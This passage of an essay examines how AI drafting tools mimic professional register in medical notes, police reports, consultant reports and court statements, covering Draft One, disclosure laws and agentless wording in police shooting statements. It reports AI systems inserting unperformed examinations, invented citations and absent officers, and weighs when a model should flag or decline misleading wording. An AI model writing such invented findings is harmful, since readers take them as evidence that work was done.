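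Some managers now check for that kind of wording. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that first-line managers there make sure records are personal to the child or family and don't look as if AI wrote them. Social workers will produce a better record if they meet that standard by going back to what the family said. If they just ask the model for plainer English, the record could still list a doll among the family's strengths, and a lawyer would have less reason to check it.

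## How a correct register can suggest work that was not done

Odd wording gave the department's lawyer in Victoria a reason to look more closely. A report in the right register gives no such reason. It can also mislead, because many stock phrases in institutional documents imply that somebody did something. When Sam's doctor writes "non-tender", she means that she pressed on the bruise and it didn't hurt. "We tested 60 payments" means that auditors went through 60 payment records, and "I saw" means that a child protection worker was in the room with Sam.

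A model trained on finished medical notes or on doctors' edits can learn to write examination findings even when nobody has examined the patient. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes a similar case from ADA, a trial tool that drafts witness statements from interviews. One of its statements included the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", but nobody had described the woman in the interview. Such descriptions are so common in witness statements that a reader would have no reason to question this one.

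### How much professional wording should prove

Readers are right to treat such phrases as evidence as long as few people write them without doing the work. Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence is. The odds that someone made a check, once the reader has seen the phrase, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

P(phrase | check made) / P(phrase | no check made)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that doctors at a clinic press on half the bruises they see, so the odds that a doctor pressed on a given bruise start at 1. They make an entry about tenderness 90% of the time when they press and, out of habit, 5% of the time when they don't. The entry is therefore 18 times as likely (0.9/0.05) if the doctor pressed, and a reader who finds it can be 18/19, or about 95%, sure that the doctor did.

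Now suppose the clinic buys a drafting tool that makes the entry 90% of the time, whether or not anyone pressed. If all the doctors use it, the ratio is 1. The reader should then be 50% sure, as she was before she opened the file. In between, the answer depends on how many of the doctors who skipped the check used the tool:

| Doctors who skipped the check and used the tool | Chance of the entry without a check | Likelihood ratio | How sure the reader should be |
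|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 1.9 | 65% |
| 100% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

Doctors who did the examination make the entry 90% of the time with or without the tool, so they don't affect the result. If the tool appeals most to doctors in a hurry, who are probably also the most likely to skip the examination, the entry loses its value as evidence faster than you would expect from the clinic's overall usage figures. A reader who doesn't know about the tool will still be 95% sure that the examination was done.

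### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some American police departments already use a tool of this kind, Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon. The officer selects a recording, software transcribes its audio, and an OpenAI model turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual form of a police report. The officer can edit it before signing. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2024) quotes an Axon executive who says the company adapts the model with a "law enforcement layer" of instructions on what a good police report looks like, what to include and when to ask the officer for more.

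The tool is therefore built to get the register right, including the "I". But when the model writes "I", the officer has not yet given any account. EFF, a digital rights group that studied Axon's manuals and police records, found that Draft One used only the words on the recording, not the video, so it had no information about where the officer was looking.

A draft might say "I heard the passenger mention a gun" when the microphone picked up a remark that the officer missed. Whether a search was lawful can depend on what the officer knew at the time, so, as Stanley warns, the sentence could supply a justification after the fact. The officer may not be lying by signing the report after reading the draft, because people's memories absorb what they learn later.

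Stanley wants officers to give their account before they see any recording. An officer may notice that someone is frightened, which a camera can miss, and may overlook something obvious on the video. The recording and the officer's memory are separate pieces of evidence, and each can expose mistakes in the other. A report generated from the recording gives the court only a summary of that recording, but because it is written in the first person, it looks like separate evidence from the officer.

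The draft can influence the evidence again when the officer testifies. Trials often take place months or years after an arrest, and officers reread their reports beforehand to refresh their memories. By then, an officer may be unable to tell a remembered detail from one the model supplied.

Writing official prose also means making choices that a transcript leaves open. People say "yeah" to show that they are listening, and EFF asks whether the tool would treat that as agreement or even a confession. EFF doesn't give an example of this happening, but a report writer who turns conversation into "he agreed that" has to decide what the "yeah" meant, and someone who was there is better placed to decide.

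In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced police reports with three kinds of AI technology and found an error of this type. *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by the project's organiser, describes an assault case in which the input recorded, without giving a reason, that the victim had not gone to a medical facility. The finished report stated that the victim had refused transport, which implies that somebody offered it. A defence lawyer could use that sentence to suggest that the injuries were minor.

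The same memo recounts a more famous mistake from Utah. An officer uploaded a recording with a film playing in the background, and the resulting report described the officer turning into a frog. Any reader would notice that error. "Refused transport" is more dangerous because many real reports would contain the same phrase.

Generated reports may also remove a restraint on officers. Stanley takes this argument from Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology. Having to write down the reason for a stop or search reminds officers that they need one, and supervisors can see from what they write who doesn't understand the legal limits. If the tool writes a plausible reason, the officer doesn't have to think of one, and the supervisor can't tell from it whether the officer understands those limits.

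### Why prosecutors in King County refused the reports

In September 2024 the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, which covers Seattle, became the first prosecutor's office in the United States to announce it would not accept AI-generated police reports. *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025), a briefing for elected prosecutors, reprints the office's reasons. The office had seen "an otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

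The office worried that an officer with a lot to review and a deadline could easily overlook the extra name and then tell a court that the report was accurate. If the defence proved otherwise, the officer would have no way to show that the error was an oversight and not a lie. Prosecutors keep lists of officers whose word they can't rely on, and they have to tell the defence about such problems, so one wrong name could damage an officer's credibility in unrelated cases for years.

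A small change of wording can matter as much as a wrong name, and the report would read equally well with or without it. In one of Green's hypothetical examples, an officer making a lawful traffic stop sees drugs in plain view on top of the glove compartment, but the report places them inside it. A court could find the search unlawful as a result. In another, the car's owner refuses a search and a passenger urges the owner to allow it, but the report records that the owner consented.

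The office said it did not fear new technology and hoped such reports would soon become reliable. Models have improved greatly since 2024, and a current one would probably name fewer officers who weren't there. But an audio recording still doesn't capture what an officer saw or smelled, so better models would resolve only part of the objection.

### What the records show about who wrote what

When EFF investigated in 2025, Draft One did not keep the text it generated. The officer edited the draft, signed an acknowledgement and copied the text into the police report. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager told a panel, "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", explaining that the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

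The remaining logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not which sentences the officer had written. Some departments couldn't list the reports involved. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were not searchable. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which puts a disclosure at the bottom of each one, searched for the tool's name and found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025.

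Another Axon representative defended deleting drafts by comparing the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. But the software writes the first draft, and that draft is the only record of what the software contributed. Without it, nobody can find out how often officers correct the drafts, or whether a threatening gesture in a report came from the officer or the model. Deleting it also lets an officer blame the tool for a lie, and leaves an honest officer unable to prove that the tool was at fault.

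Like the doctor's entry, the officer's signature is weaker evidence than it looks, because signing takes a second whether or not the officer has read the text. Axon also told one police department about a bug that had at least three times let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

### An examination and a list of references

Medical scribe tools, which draft notes from recorded consultations, make a similar mistake with procedures. The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors in northern California began using such a tool in 2023, published an example in 2024. A doctor had talked about scheduling a prostate examination, and the draft note recorded that the examination had taken place. The difference is little more than a verb tense, but another doctor relying on the note might decide that the patient didn't need the examination.

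A reference in a consultant's report implies that somebody found the source and read it. The Australian federal employment department paid Deloitte's Australian firm about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises welfare recipients. The report, delivered in 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed because it credited a colleague with a book that the colleague never wrote.

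Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a GPT-4o system, and agreed to repay part of its fee. It maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. That may be true, but the references still gave the department a false reason to trust any conclusions that did not depend on them, and any that did needed to be rechecked.

Like the Ontario therapists who had attended the sessions, Rudge knew things that were not in the document. Most officials don't know which books a law professor has written.

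### Whether polished wording makes errors harder to find

The Carnegie Mellon team also asked experienced police officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. They had no training in editing machine-written text, and no real case depended on their corrections. Officers at work might therefore do better, though they might also do worse at the end of a shift.

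These officers had not witnessed the events, so they were closer to the position of a supervisor or prosecutor than to that of an officer reviewing a draft of their own report. The experiment also varied the type of error but not the style, so it can't show whether official wording made the knife easier to miss. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a figure that medical trainees were only 55% accurate at detecting AI hallucinations, but that figure can't show whether wording affected detection either.

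In 1978, the psychologists Erickson, Lind and colleagues isolated the effect of style in court testimony by keeping the content the same. Participants heard or read the evidence from a witness who either spoke directly or used many hedges, hesitations and intensifiers such as "very". On the whole, they found the direct witness more credible.

Kim, Liao and colleagues ran a comparable test in 2024 with AI answers to medical questions. Some answers opened with first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". People who saw these openings agreed with the AI less often and got more of the questions right, because they were less inclined to accept its mistakes. This is direct evidence that wording can affect whether people catch errors.

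Both results suggest that flat, confident prose makes readers less careful, and clinical notes and police reports contain a lot of it. But hedging is only one feature of a register, and prosecutors may not judge reports the way students judge a witness. A police department could test this with the Carnegie Mellon method by giving officers two versions of a report with the same planted errors, one in standard police prose and one in the style of a chat assistant. If officers caught more errors in the chat version, the department would know that improving a tool's register makes its errors harder to catch.

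### Disclosure, signatures and first drafts

California has tried to restore some of the lost information by law. SB 524 became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), and police agencies had to adopt a policy under it by 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore. "Too often, police narratives become the default truth," said Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, explaining her support for the bill in a California State Senate press release.

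The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces, has four main requirements for a report that AI wrote in whole or in part:

- The report must name every AI program used and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
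- The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and of any video or audio footage behind the report.

The law also provides that only the signed report, not a draft, can be an officer's statement. Some summaries overstate the law's requirements. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore describes a duty to keep all drafts and log who made edits, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions an audit trail of later changes, but the text requires neither.

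Disclosure corrects the belief of a reader who had never heard of the tool. In the invented clinic, it would lower her confidence from 95% towards 50%. She still wouldn't know which doctors pressed on the bruise, so careful doctors lose credit along with careless ones. The Californian sentence has the same weakness. It applies whether a model built the report from a soundtrack or tidied up an officer's own dictation, so the reader doesn't learn which statements rest on the officer's memory.

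A signature is stronger evidence that a check was done if signing falsely is risky. Suppose every doctor in the clinic uses the tool, but the threat of discipline makes four out of five doctors who skipped the check delete the entry. The chance that the entry appears when no check was done falls from 90% to 18%, the likelihood ratio rises to 5, and the reader can again be 83% sure that the check was done. The threat works only if the clinic can catch false entries.

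A kept draft is one way to do that for police reports. A defence lawyer can compare it with the signed report to see what the officer added, corrected or deleted. In King County's example, the officer could at least show that the extra officer's name came from the draft, if it appeared there. But the comparison can't show whether the officer checked an unchanged sentence or never read it. And if an officer generates several drafts and works from the third, the first is the only one the law clearly requires the agency to keep.

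The definition of AI may leave a larger gap. It covers systems that draft reports from camera footage or enhance an officer's dictated report, but it may not cover ChatGPT when an officer types in a few notes and pastes the answer into a report. Officers use general assistants this way. The Federation of American Scientists cites a judge who learned that an immigration agent had written reports with ChatGPT and remarked that this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

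Utah also requires a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have checked the report. Neither state's rules ensure that the checking is done well. Axon offers departments a setting that inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to see whether officers remove them. Its chief executive conceded in 2024 that most agencies didn't want it. Removing such a sentence shows only that the officer skimmed the report. The Federation of American Scientists suggests planting the kinds of errors that models actually make. It also notes that police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a monthly audit that compared generated reports with the video.

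Checking each sentence of a report against the officer's memory is likely to use up some of any time the report-writing tools save. A randomised trial in one police department, which Stanley cites, found that officers with the tool finished their reports no faster than those without it. Individual officers have reported large savings, though, and newer tools may do better.

### Links to sources and blank fields

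A tool can link each statement to the recording, so that a reader who doubts "the driver told me that he had drunk two beers" can click and hear him say it. Links would have exposed both the invented description of the woman and the prostate examination, since nothing in either recording supported them. A recording can't capture a smell, so "his breath smelled of alcohol" would have no link, and a prosecutor would see that the statement depends on the officer.

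Readers may wrongly take a citation as a sign that a statement is more reliable. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave four social workers in South Korea an AI scribe with citations for two weeks of home visits to older people. The workers found and corrected errors, and the tool picked up information they had missed. But the workers also came to treat the recording and citations as an authority to weigh against their own observations. In a police report, a statement with a link could likewise seem truer than one without, even if the unlinked statement records the only thing the officer noticed that the camera missed.

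Four people using the tool for two weeks can't show how common this is. And however many people use it, a reader who checks every link will not find out what the draft left out, just as the model judges did not catch omissions in clinical notes.

Blank fields deal with missing work more directly. Draft One inserts bracketed placeholders where the officer should add details. In the assault case, a draft with "[reason victim was not transported]" would have been safer than one with "refused". But EFF points out that an officer can quickly delete a placeholder, leaving a report that reads smoothly and shows no sign that anything is missing. The deletion would be visible to a Californian defence lawyer who had the first draft, but not to a judge who had only the report.

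A department could prevent this by requiring an entry in certain fields and accepting "not asked" or "not examined" as an answer. Sam's doctor could write "tenderness not tested", and the next doctor would know to check for it. But if a supervisor sends back every note that says "not examined", doctors will learn to write "non-tender" instead, whether or not they use a model.

Stanley proposes a simpler arrangement for the police. The officer dictates an account of what happened, software transcribes and lightly tidies it, and the department keeps the audio. The report can still have the standard layout and wording, and anyone who doubts a sentence can hear what the officer said. California's rules on disclosure and drafts apply at least to tools of this kind that use generative AI to enhance a dictated report.

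### Rules for witness statements

Some courts go further and try to keep generated text out of evidence. In New South Wales, *Supreme Court Practice Note SC Gen 23* (2025) forbids using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, which must reflect the person's own knowledge. It also forbids using AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing a witness's evidence". Each statement must include a declaration that nobody used AI in these ways.

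The ban on rephrasing treats a witness's wording as part of the evidence. If Sam's aunt tells a solicitor that he "came off the swing funny", a model may not change that to "fell in an unusual manner", even though the meaning is close. The note allows tools that only correct spelling and grammar, transcribe or translate, and it allows AI for work that only prepares for drafting. On its face, the note would rule out a police witness statement that a model had composed from body-camera audio, because composing a narrative goes well beyond transcription.

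The rule is still in force but may change. The court's Chief Justice, Bell (2025), invited the profession to comment on it by 18 December 2025, though Lawyers Weekly has reported him saying of the court's caution, "I am unapologetic about this". A list in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, is current to 9 June 2026. It marks the note as under review and shows that several other courts and tribunals in the state have adopted it. In September 2026, *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* (Williams, Roe and colleagues, 2026) still described the ban as current and called the state's disclosure rules the most prescriptive of those it compared.

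The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) sets a looser rule. It does not ban AI from affidavits, but a person who makes one represents that it reflects their own recollection, knowledge or experience. They must disclose any AI use that could affect whether the court admits the evidence or how it assesses it, and any use of AI to summarise or analyse information on which a witness relies. The disclosure must appear at the start of the document and state where and how they used AI. A judge would learn more from this than from California's single sentence.

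England and Wales may soon require a declaration too. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, describes the final recommendations of a working group of the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body. Witnesses of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced the substantive content" of their statement. Experts would also make a declaration about AI use, but the group rejected declarations for most other court documents. The bodies that make the rules have yet to act on these recommendations.

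The word "influenced" will be hard to apply. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers saying that even routine preparation and research might count. A witness who asked a chat assistant to explain a contract before writing about it may not know whether to sign the declaration. A court also can't tell from the text of the statement whether the declaration is true, because a model can write a plain, hesitant first-person account on request. The penalty for lying gives the declaration its force, but only if there is some chance that a lie will be discovered.

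A court can act on a witness's use of AI when the AI text survives, as it did in a rape case in England. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) reports that the only prosecution witness had used AI to prepare and had a summary of their recollections, practice questions for cross-examination and suggested answers on their phone. The trial judge decided that this was coaching and halted the case.

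The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, though it said that witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing with AI. The jury could see all the AI material and judge the witness's answers against it. The witness had also given their main account in a recorded interview long before they used AI, so only the cross-examination was in doubt. If a police officer dictated an account before opening a generated draft, and the department kept both, a court could make much the same comparison.

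## When the institution's own conventions mislead readers

Even when a police officer gives an honest account of a shooting, the department's usual wording can mislead the public by leaving out who fired. A model that matches this convention will mislead readers in the same way. Researchers have tested how readers respond to such conventions in contracts, medical notes and news reports of police killings.

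### Police wording that leaves out who fired

In 2021 a Los Angeles police officer fired at a suspect. A bullet went through a wall and killed Valentina Orellana-Peralta, a 14-year-old girl in a dressing room. The department tweeted that "an OIS occurred" (an officer-involved shooting) and that officers had found a girl "who was struck by gunfire". The tweet also mentioned an officer's round going through the wall, so a careful reader could work out who had shot her.

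*Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wording like this changes readers' judgments. In March 2022, the researchers gave 2,402 US adults a short story about a real police killing, with identifying details removed. Each participant read one of four versions, chosen at random, some of which added that the dead man "was reportedly armed". At the end, participants retold the story in their own words, and the researchers classified half of the retellings.

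| Headline | Retellings that state an officer shot or killed the man | Retellings in the active voice |
|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 92% | 73% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | 91% | 59% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 90% | 46% |
| "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | 76% | 38% |

Together, the last two versions lowered the share of participants who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13%. Support fell by 7% for departmental penalties and 8% for legal penalties. Mentioning that the dead man had a weapon lowered the share who held the officer responsible by the same 9 points as leaving out the officer, but it had a much larger effect on support for penalties.

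The ordinary passive, "was killed by a police officer", made no significant difference to any of these judgments. A style checker that looks for passives would flag the second headline, which did little harm, but not the fourth, which contains no passive. Counting passives would also be a poor way to check a model. GPT-4o, for example, used fewer agentless passives than people but more nominalisations, and "officer-involved shooting" is a nominalisation.

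Nearly everyone who read the third headline understood that an officer had shot the man, so the wording probably changed how they reacted to the facts. The fourth may have changed what some readers thought had happened, since about a quarter of its readers didn't mention an officer shooting anyone. But participants tended to copy the grammar they had read, so some of that quarter may have understood that an officer shot him. Both headlines contained "officer-involved shooting", and the experiment can't separate the effect of that phrase from the effect of leaving out the killer.

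The passive may matter more in other kinds of report. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read invented reports of rape. They assigned more responsibility to the victim when she was the grammatical subject of most sentences, as she is when the attack is described in the passive. In another experiment, men held the attacker more responsible after reading a report in the active voice, while women's ratings did not change.

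American television news often obscures who killed someone. Moreno-Medina and colleagues examined about 193,000 news stories from 2013 to 2019 and found passives, nominalisations, missing agents or verbs such as "died" in 35.6% of stories about police killings, compared with 28.8% of stories about other gun homicides. They included other homicides only if the story identified a suspect, because a reporter can't name an unknown killer. The difference was about twice as large when the person police killed was not reported to be armed.

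The police's own reports may explain the pattern, which station ownership and audience politics did not. The researchers compared official accounts with television coverage for 60 killings by six departments. When a department left out who had fired, the coverage more often did too, especially on local stations. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the wording of a police statement can reach many people who never read the statement.

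Leaving out the agent is often harmless. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of research writing about AI in universities, found 800 passives using rough automatic rules, and 780 of them named no agent. It treats phrases such as "findings indicate" as a common academic habit that need not be evasive. A sentence like "Verification is essential" is more of a problem because readers can't tell who has to verify.

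A writer should therefore ask whether the reader needs to know who acted, and whether the writer knows. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) takes a stricter view and lists agentless passives and nominalisations among the ways a model can show political bias, because they favour the actor left out of the sentence. A developer could end up training a model to avoid wording that a police department's house style requires.

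### Contracts that even lawyers find hard to remember

Contracts often interrupt a sentence to define one of the parties. An invented example is "The Supplier, which term includes any company that the Supplier controls or comes to control, shall deliver the software by 1 June." Linguists call this centre-embedding. Readers have to hold the subject in mind until they reach the verb, and the contract would be easier to read if the definition had its own sentence.

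MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* describes two experiments in which Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson compared contract extracts written in legalese with plain versions. In the first, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*, 105 American lawyers read the extracts and answered questions about them. They recalled about 45% of the legalese and just over 50% of the plain text. In an earlier study, people who weren't lawyers had recalled about 38% of the legalese and 45% to 50% of the plain text. Laypeople therefore remembered about as much of the plain text as lawyers did of the legalese, though both groups still forgot about half.

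In the second experiment, another group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain versions as better written, equally enforceable and more acceptable to clients. The researchers concluded that lawyers mostly copy old contracts and add to them, perhaps because those contracts have already held up. They had also considered other explanations, such as lawyers wanting to sound like lawyers or to protect their fees.

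Copying can't fully explain why legal prose is convoluted. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (2024), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson report that people with no legal training also write in a more convoluted way when asked to write an official law, apparently to signal authority. Models learn what "formal" means from people's writing, so a user who asks for "something formal" may get convoluted prose for a similar reason.

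The experiments may exaggerate how much a typical contract would gain from plain wording. Ken Adams, in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, notes that one of the traditional extracts contained words that real contracts rarely use. Among contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, "scienter" appeared in 13 and "negligence" in 3,742. Adams, who writes a style manual for contracts and dislikes legalese himself, also objects to the question about enforceability. The researchers had written each pair of extracts to mean the same thing, so lawyers had little reason to think that only one of them would be enforceable.

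### Medical notes that cast doubt on the patient

Attributing statements to their source makes Sam's court report trustworthy, but it can do harm in a medical note. *Beyond Words*, a paper on teaching medical students about the language of records, contrasts a patient "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". Both mean that he rated his pain ten out of ten, but the second can suggest that the writer doubts him.

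The paper recommends teaching with two sample notes that Anna Goddu and colleagues wrote for an experiment. Both describe an imaginary 28-year-old man who comes to an emergency department with severe pain from sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. The medical information is identical, but one note is neutral and the other uses wording from real records at the same hospital. In the neutral note, he "is not tolerating" an oxygen mask and "still has 10/10 pain". In the other, he "refuses" the mask and insists that his pain is "still a 10".

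The researchers randomly assigned 413 medical students and junior doctors to read one of the notes. On a scale from 7 to 35, where higher scores mean a more positive attitude to the patient, readers of the neutral note averaged 25.1 and readers of the other note averaged 20.3. The junior doctors also chose the patient's pain treatment. On a scale from 2 to 7, where higher scores mean stronger treatment, they averaged 5.3 after the neutral note and 4.7 after the other note.

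Many readers could see the problem. Only 45% of those who read the negative note thought its author had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient, compared with 88% for the neutral note. But as a group, they still thought less of the patient.

The notes in the experiment differed in about 20 ways, and nobody can tell which mattered. *When Words Shape Care*, which describes a course for first-year medical students, presents the experiment as a test of just one, calling the patient a "sickler". Some of the other differences were irrelevant details, such as time spent with friends outside a McDonald's, and cutting those is a different task from rewording. The patient was imaginary and the participants came from a single medical centre, so the size of the effect on real treatment is unknown.

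Doctors still have reason to record who told them what. Someone else might have seen Sam fall off the swing, so the next reader needs to know that the account came from his mother. But only the patient can feel his pain, and the "subjective" heading in a SOAP note already shows that he reported it. Writing "Pain 10/10" under that heading records the source without suggesting disbelief.

Neutral wording can also mislead readers if it changes the facts. A model should write that a patient is "not tolerating" a mask only if the patient can't bear it, because the next doctor may need to know whether the patient said no. If the patient did say no, the model should write "declined" rather than "refuses."

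Estimates of how often stigmatizing language appears in medical records vary widely. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found it in 1 in 40 hospital admission notes, and in 1 in 15 of those for patients with diabetes. It appeared more often in notes about Black patients than in those about White patients. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions, because the lower figures count only well-documented words and phrases about three conditions.

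Nobody appears to have published a count of wording like "refuses" in notes written by AI scribes. A scribe that works only from a recording might write more neutral notes, since it has no access to opinions the doctor keeps private. But a model fine-tuned on a hospital's finished notes would learn to write "refuses" too. It could keep doing so after the doctors had stopped, because a hospital that changes its wording this year still has decades of old notes. Language models can also detect such wording, so a hospital could use one to screen the notes before training on them.

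### What settled wording protects

Letting a model rewrite all such language is risky because some phrases carry a legal meaning that a plainer version could lose. If a contract makes time "of the essence", a party who misses the deadline may give the other side the right to end the contract. "The Supplier should deliver on time" sounds similar but might not have that effect. A dispute over the change could then cost the parties more than they would have saved in reading time.

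The experiments on contracts can't rule out this risk. Adams notes that the one pair of extracts he examined contained no phrases of this kind, and that including them would have undermined the comparison because the two versions might then have differed in meaning. He also lists "time of the essence" and "indemnify and hold harmless" among the phrases that cause disputes, so familiar wording is safe only if the people who rely on it agree about what it means.

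A model can often tell which parts of a convention are risky to change. Moving a definition out of the middle of a sentence in a contract usually doesn't change the parties' duties, though a lawyer should check. Replacing "indemnify" may change what someone owes. Some police departments issue a particular kind of report whenever an officer fires a gun, so "officer-involved shooting" is a useful name for that category of incident. A department can keep the phrase as the report's title and still state in the first sentence who shot whom.

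A drafting tool also has no mandate to reform a profession. When a hospital changes how its doctors write, somebody has made that decision and can answer for it. If a developer changed the default wording of a tool that 500 hospitals use, the writing at all of them would change at once, and most of their doctors would never know that anyone had decided this. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions instead of their own view of what benefits society. It says the company would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

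This argument limits what a model should change without telling anyone. The model can still point out a misleading convention, just as a junior lawyer with no mandate to reform contract law can tell a partner that a clause is unclear.

### Four ways to handle one sentence

Suppose a police press officer asks a model to draft a public statement. According to the officer's notes, Officer Grant fired twice at Daniel Cole, who was holding a kitchen knife, and one shot hit him. He died in hospital. Nobody else fired. In the department's usual style, the statement would begin:

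> At approximately 2140 hours an officer-involved shooting occurred, and one adult male later died.

The model could write that sentence. This would give the press officer what the department normally publishes and the public the version most like the fourth headline in the experiment. Leaving out the shooter would be more defensible if several people had fired and nobody yet knew whose bullet hit Cole, but "investigators have not established who shot him" would still tell readers more.

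The model could write the sentence and add a note to the press officer, such as "This leaves out who fired, although it's in your notes. Some readers may not realise that an officer shot him." The note takes a few seconds to read and leaves the decision with the department. It helps the public only if the press officer acts on it, and people will soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on every draft.

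Offering a plainer version beside the usual one makes it easier to act:

> At about 9.40 pm an officer shot a man who was holding a kitchen knife. The man later died in hospital.

This wording doesn't name the officer or suggest that the shooting was unlawful. It includes the knife because plain wording can mislead too, and the experiment showed how much a weapon affects readers' judgments. The drawback is that the press officer has two versions to check. In a contract, the original clause could stay unchanged, and the second version could explain it to the client.

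Finally, the model could refuse to write a particular phrase. "A man died after shots were exchanged" would be false, because only Officer Grant fired. A true sentence can also deceive. If the press officer asked for "a man died of a gunshot wound shortly after officers arrived" so that people would think he had shot himself, the model should decline to write that sentence and explain why. It can still draft the rest of the statement, since the department has a legitimate need for one.

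If the press officer has asked only for a statement, the model should write the plain version and use "officer-involved shooting" only in the title. If the department's manual requires the phrase, the model should use it, point out the problem once and supply the alternative. It should object more strongly to "died in" than to "was killed in", because the experiment suggests that "died in" may leave more readers unsure of what happened. The model should refuse only wording that would give readers a false belief about something important, not a phrase that merely softens their reaction.

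### When the department insists

Suppose the press officer reads the note, rejects the plain version and tells the model to keep the usual sentence. If the model helps as asked, the institution will publish a sentence that some readers will misunderstand.

Under OpenAI's rule on truthfulness, the model couldn't write "shots were exchanged" without an explicit instruction. But "an officer-involved shooting occurred" is true, so the rule doesn't clearly forbid it. OpenAI says that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any departure from the facts "transparent and legible". That works when the person who gives the instruction also reads the answer. Here the press officer knows what the sentence leaves out, but the members of the public who read it don't.

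The rules that no user can override don't obviously help either. OpenAI says they mostly cover catastrophic risks, physical harm, breaking the law and attempts to undermine the order of authority. Given that description, a model would probably raise its concern and then write the sentence.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deals with misleading wording more directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) forbids Claude to deceive people through "technically true statements", selective emphasis or misleading implicature (what a sentence suggests without stating it). At first sight, this would rule out the department's sentence.

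However, those honesty rules cover only Claude's sincere assertions. A statement issued in the department's name arguably isn't one, much as a persuasive essay written for a user isn't. Askell and colleagues leave such cases to the rules on avoiding harm. Under these, Anthropic doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive documents, and Claude has to weigh how likely, severe and widespread the harm would be against the benefits of helping.

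Claude also has to meet a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what it is told to do. So its use of "officer-involved shooting" would be harder to justify if Claude chose the phrase than if the department insisted on it. Anthropic wants Claude to assume that a business has a legitimate reason for an unusual instruction, but give it less benefit of the doubt the more harmful the instruction could be. A police department might have such a reason if, for example, its lawyers wanted the same neutral opening for every shooting under investigation.

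Neither company discusses stock phrases in institutional documents, so how their rules apply here has to be inferred. Both would probably allow the department's sentence if the model raised its concern first. Both give a model reason to reject "shots were exchanged" when nobody has explicitly asked for something false. They may differ over the true sentence meant to suggest suicide, because Anthropic counts deceiving outsiders as a harm to weigh, while OpenAI's account of its rules leaves a model more room to follow an explicit instruction.

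Under either set of rules, the press officer may be the wrong person to hear the objection, because press officers often can't change the manual. A department could have its tool record each required phrase it flags and send the list to whoever maintains the manual. That person can ask the lawyers whether "an officer shot a man" would cause legal problems and, if not, change the rule for every future statement.
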